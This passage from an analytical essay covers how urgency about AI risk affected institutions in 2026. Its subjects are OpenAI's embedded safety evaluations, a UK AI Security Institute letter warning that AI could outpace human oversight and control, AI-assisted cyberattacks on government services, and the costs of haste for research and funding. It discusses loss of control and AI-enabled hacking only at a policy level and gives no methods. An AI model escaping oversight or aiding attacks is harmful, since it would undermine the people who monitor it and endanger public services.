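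The programme that followed was narrower than promised. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a plan for six people to spend four months at OpenAI. They will have access only to agreed subjects, but may disclose those limits publicly. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project to review OpenAI's own alignment tests.

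Many safety researchers thought OpenAI's new safety programme fell far short of what Altman had promised, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz was glad the programme existed, since nobody had forced OpenAI to start it, but agreed that it didn't give evaluators employee-level access. He noted that OpenAI presented it as fulfilling October's accord with the White House and did not mention the earlier pledge.

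Public pressure may have produced the promise, and the programme may have been weaker two months later because that pressure had eased. Lawyers may instead have spent the two months working out how to protect trade secrets. A longer second phase with wider access would support this second, kinder explanation.

### The letter to the British prime minister

On 29 November 2026 Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, the directors of the UK's AI Security Institute, wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham (*Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). Burnham read parts of the letter to a parliamentary committee the next day (Byrne, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, 2026). The directors believed that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", though they said they were highly uncertain. They also saw no reliable evidence that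 current safety methods would be adequate for much more capable systems (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026).

*We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out the government's response. Burnham will chair a new cabinet committee on AI. During Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, he wants other countries to agree that people must be able to control AI systems, developers must report incidents quickly, independent experts must check how developers manage risks, and AI must serve the public. These measures fall short of the ban that campaigners want. The government's Budget also put another £500 million into testing frontier AI, defending against cyberattacks and protecting schools, hospitals and councils.

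Expert worry passes the test here, at least in part, because it came first and Burnham gave it as a reason. He cited the letter and his conversations with people at the labs, and said that "even they are becoming worried" about the speed of progress. He found it "unbelievable" how fast AI had grown as an issue since he took office in July, but he did not list public fear among his reasons. He also cited cyberattacks. The previous week, an attack that seemed to involve AI had forced services at the Department for Work and Pensions offline. That attack is enough to explain why he ordered an urgent review of every department's defences.

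Parliament was also asking questions before the alarm. In a letter to the minister dated 4 September, four days before Coxon resigned, Onwurah asked whether the companies' voluntary commitments were still enough after the Hugging Face incident or whether new laws were needed.

Worry may also have affected the evidence. Burnham said that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. The rise may be real, since AI models had become much better at hacking. But victims report AI involvement only if they suspect it, and more of them would have suspected it after September. The centre could check by having analysts examine a sample of earlier attacks in the same way.

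One drawback of Burnham's reliance on the labs is that their leaders, who know the most about unreleased models, are also the people he wants to regulate. Liam Byrne, the MP who questioned him, said that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence an outside evaluator had published on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. Byrne asked whether the labs would really accept the prime minister's principles.

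### What urgency costs

Urgency has led some institutions to work faster. Coefficient Giving changed how it approves grants in its call for technical safety research so that it could distribute money sooner, and other teams were considering the same change. Claire Zabel, a senior staff member at Coefficient Giving, is building a team to prepare for the possibility that powerful AI arrives soon.

Hurrying can also make people neglect work that takes longer to pay off. Suppose a researcher can start work today or spend five years on a doctorate that would double her yearly output. If she has *T* years before superintelligence arrives, starting now gives her *T* years' worth of work and the doctorate gives her 2 × (*T* − 5), so the doctorate is better only if *T* is more than ten. In late 2023 MIRI polled most of its researchers on when human-level AI would arrive. Their median answer was 9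 years, which favours starting now, but one answer of 52 years pulled the mean up to 14.6, which favours the doctorate. The poll was also about human-level AI rather than superintelligence, so it may not give her the right deadline.

Funders also have to choose between acting quickly and building for later. Berger writes that creating a new organisation initially takes far more of his staff's time per dollar than expanding an old one, but can achieve more in the end. He would rather build for later years than raise AI spending as fast as possible in 2026, which assumes there will be enough time to benefit.

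Campaigners for a pause may need slow projects even more. Yudkowsky and Soares think people are not yet clever enough to solve alignment and should first find ways to enhance human intelligence, perhaps by copying human minds into computers. A commenter on MIRI's announcement argued that researchers should start building the field of intelligence enhancement now, so that they would be ready if governments agreed to a pause. Another replied that the technology was many decades away and dangerous AI probably only a few years. If everyone accepts that reply, a pause could begin with nobody prepared to use it.

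Haste can also lower the standard of argument. One reader asked why MIRI published its main views on LessWrong and not in peer-reviewed academic journals. Someone answered that journals were ten to a hundred times slower than the media. The reader replied that MIRI had held these views for decades, which was plenty of time to publish them in journals.

It is harder to say whether urgency has narrowed the range of views that people in the field feel comfortable holding. MIRI printed a colleague's dissent in its own announcement, which a very intolerant organisation would not have done. The comments below the announcement are more ambiguous. One reader called the new strategy merely pessimistic, "as opposed to a deceptively dignified" resignation to death, and later apologised for being nasty. At that point the comment had a clearly negative score, although more readers had marked agreement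 than disagreement. Voters may have been punishing the rudeness rather than the opinion, but anyone who saw only the score might have been discouraged from expressing a similar view.

Money may narrow opinion more than votes do, because a small organisation that depends on one large funder has a reason to agree with that funder's forecasts. Berger recognises this danger and warns against treating grantees almost like subcontractors. His own record is a good argument for funders to support people who disagree with them. For years he doubted that work on AI risk was as important as his colleagues believed, and he kept expecting progress to slow down. Now that he agrees with them, the people most likely to notice his next mistake are those who still think progress will slow.
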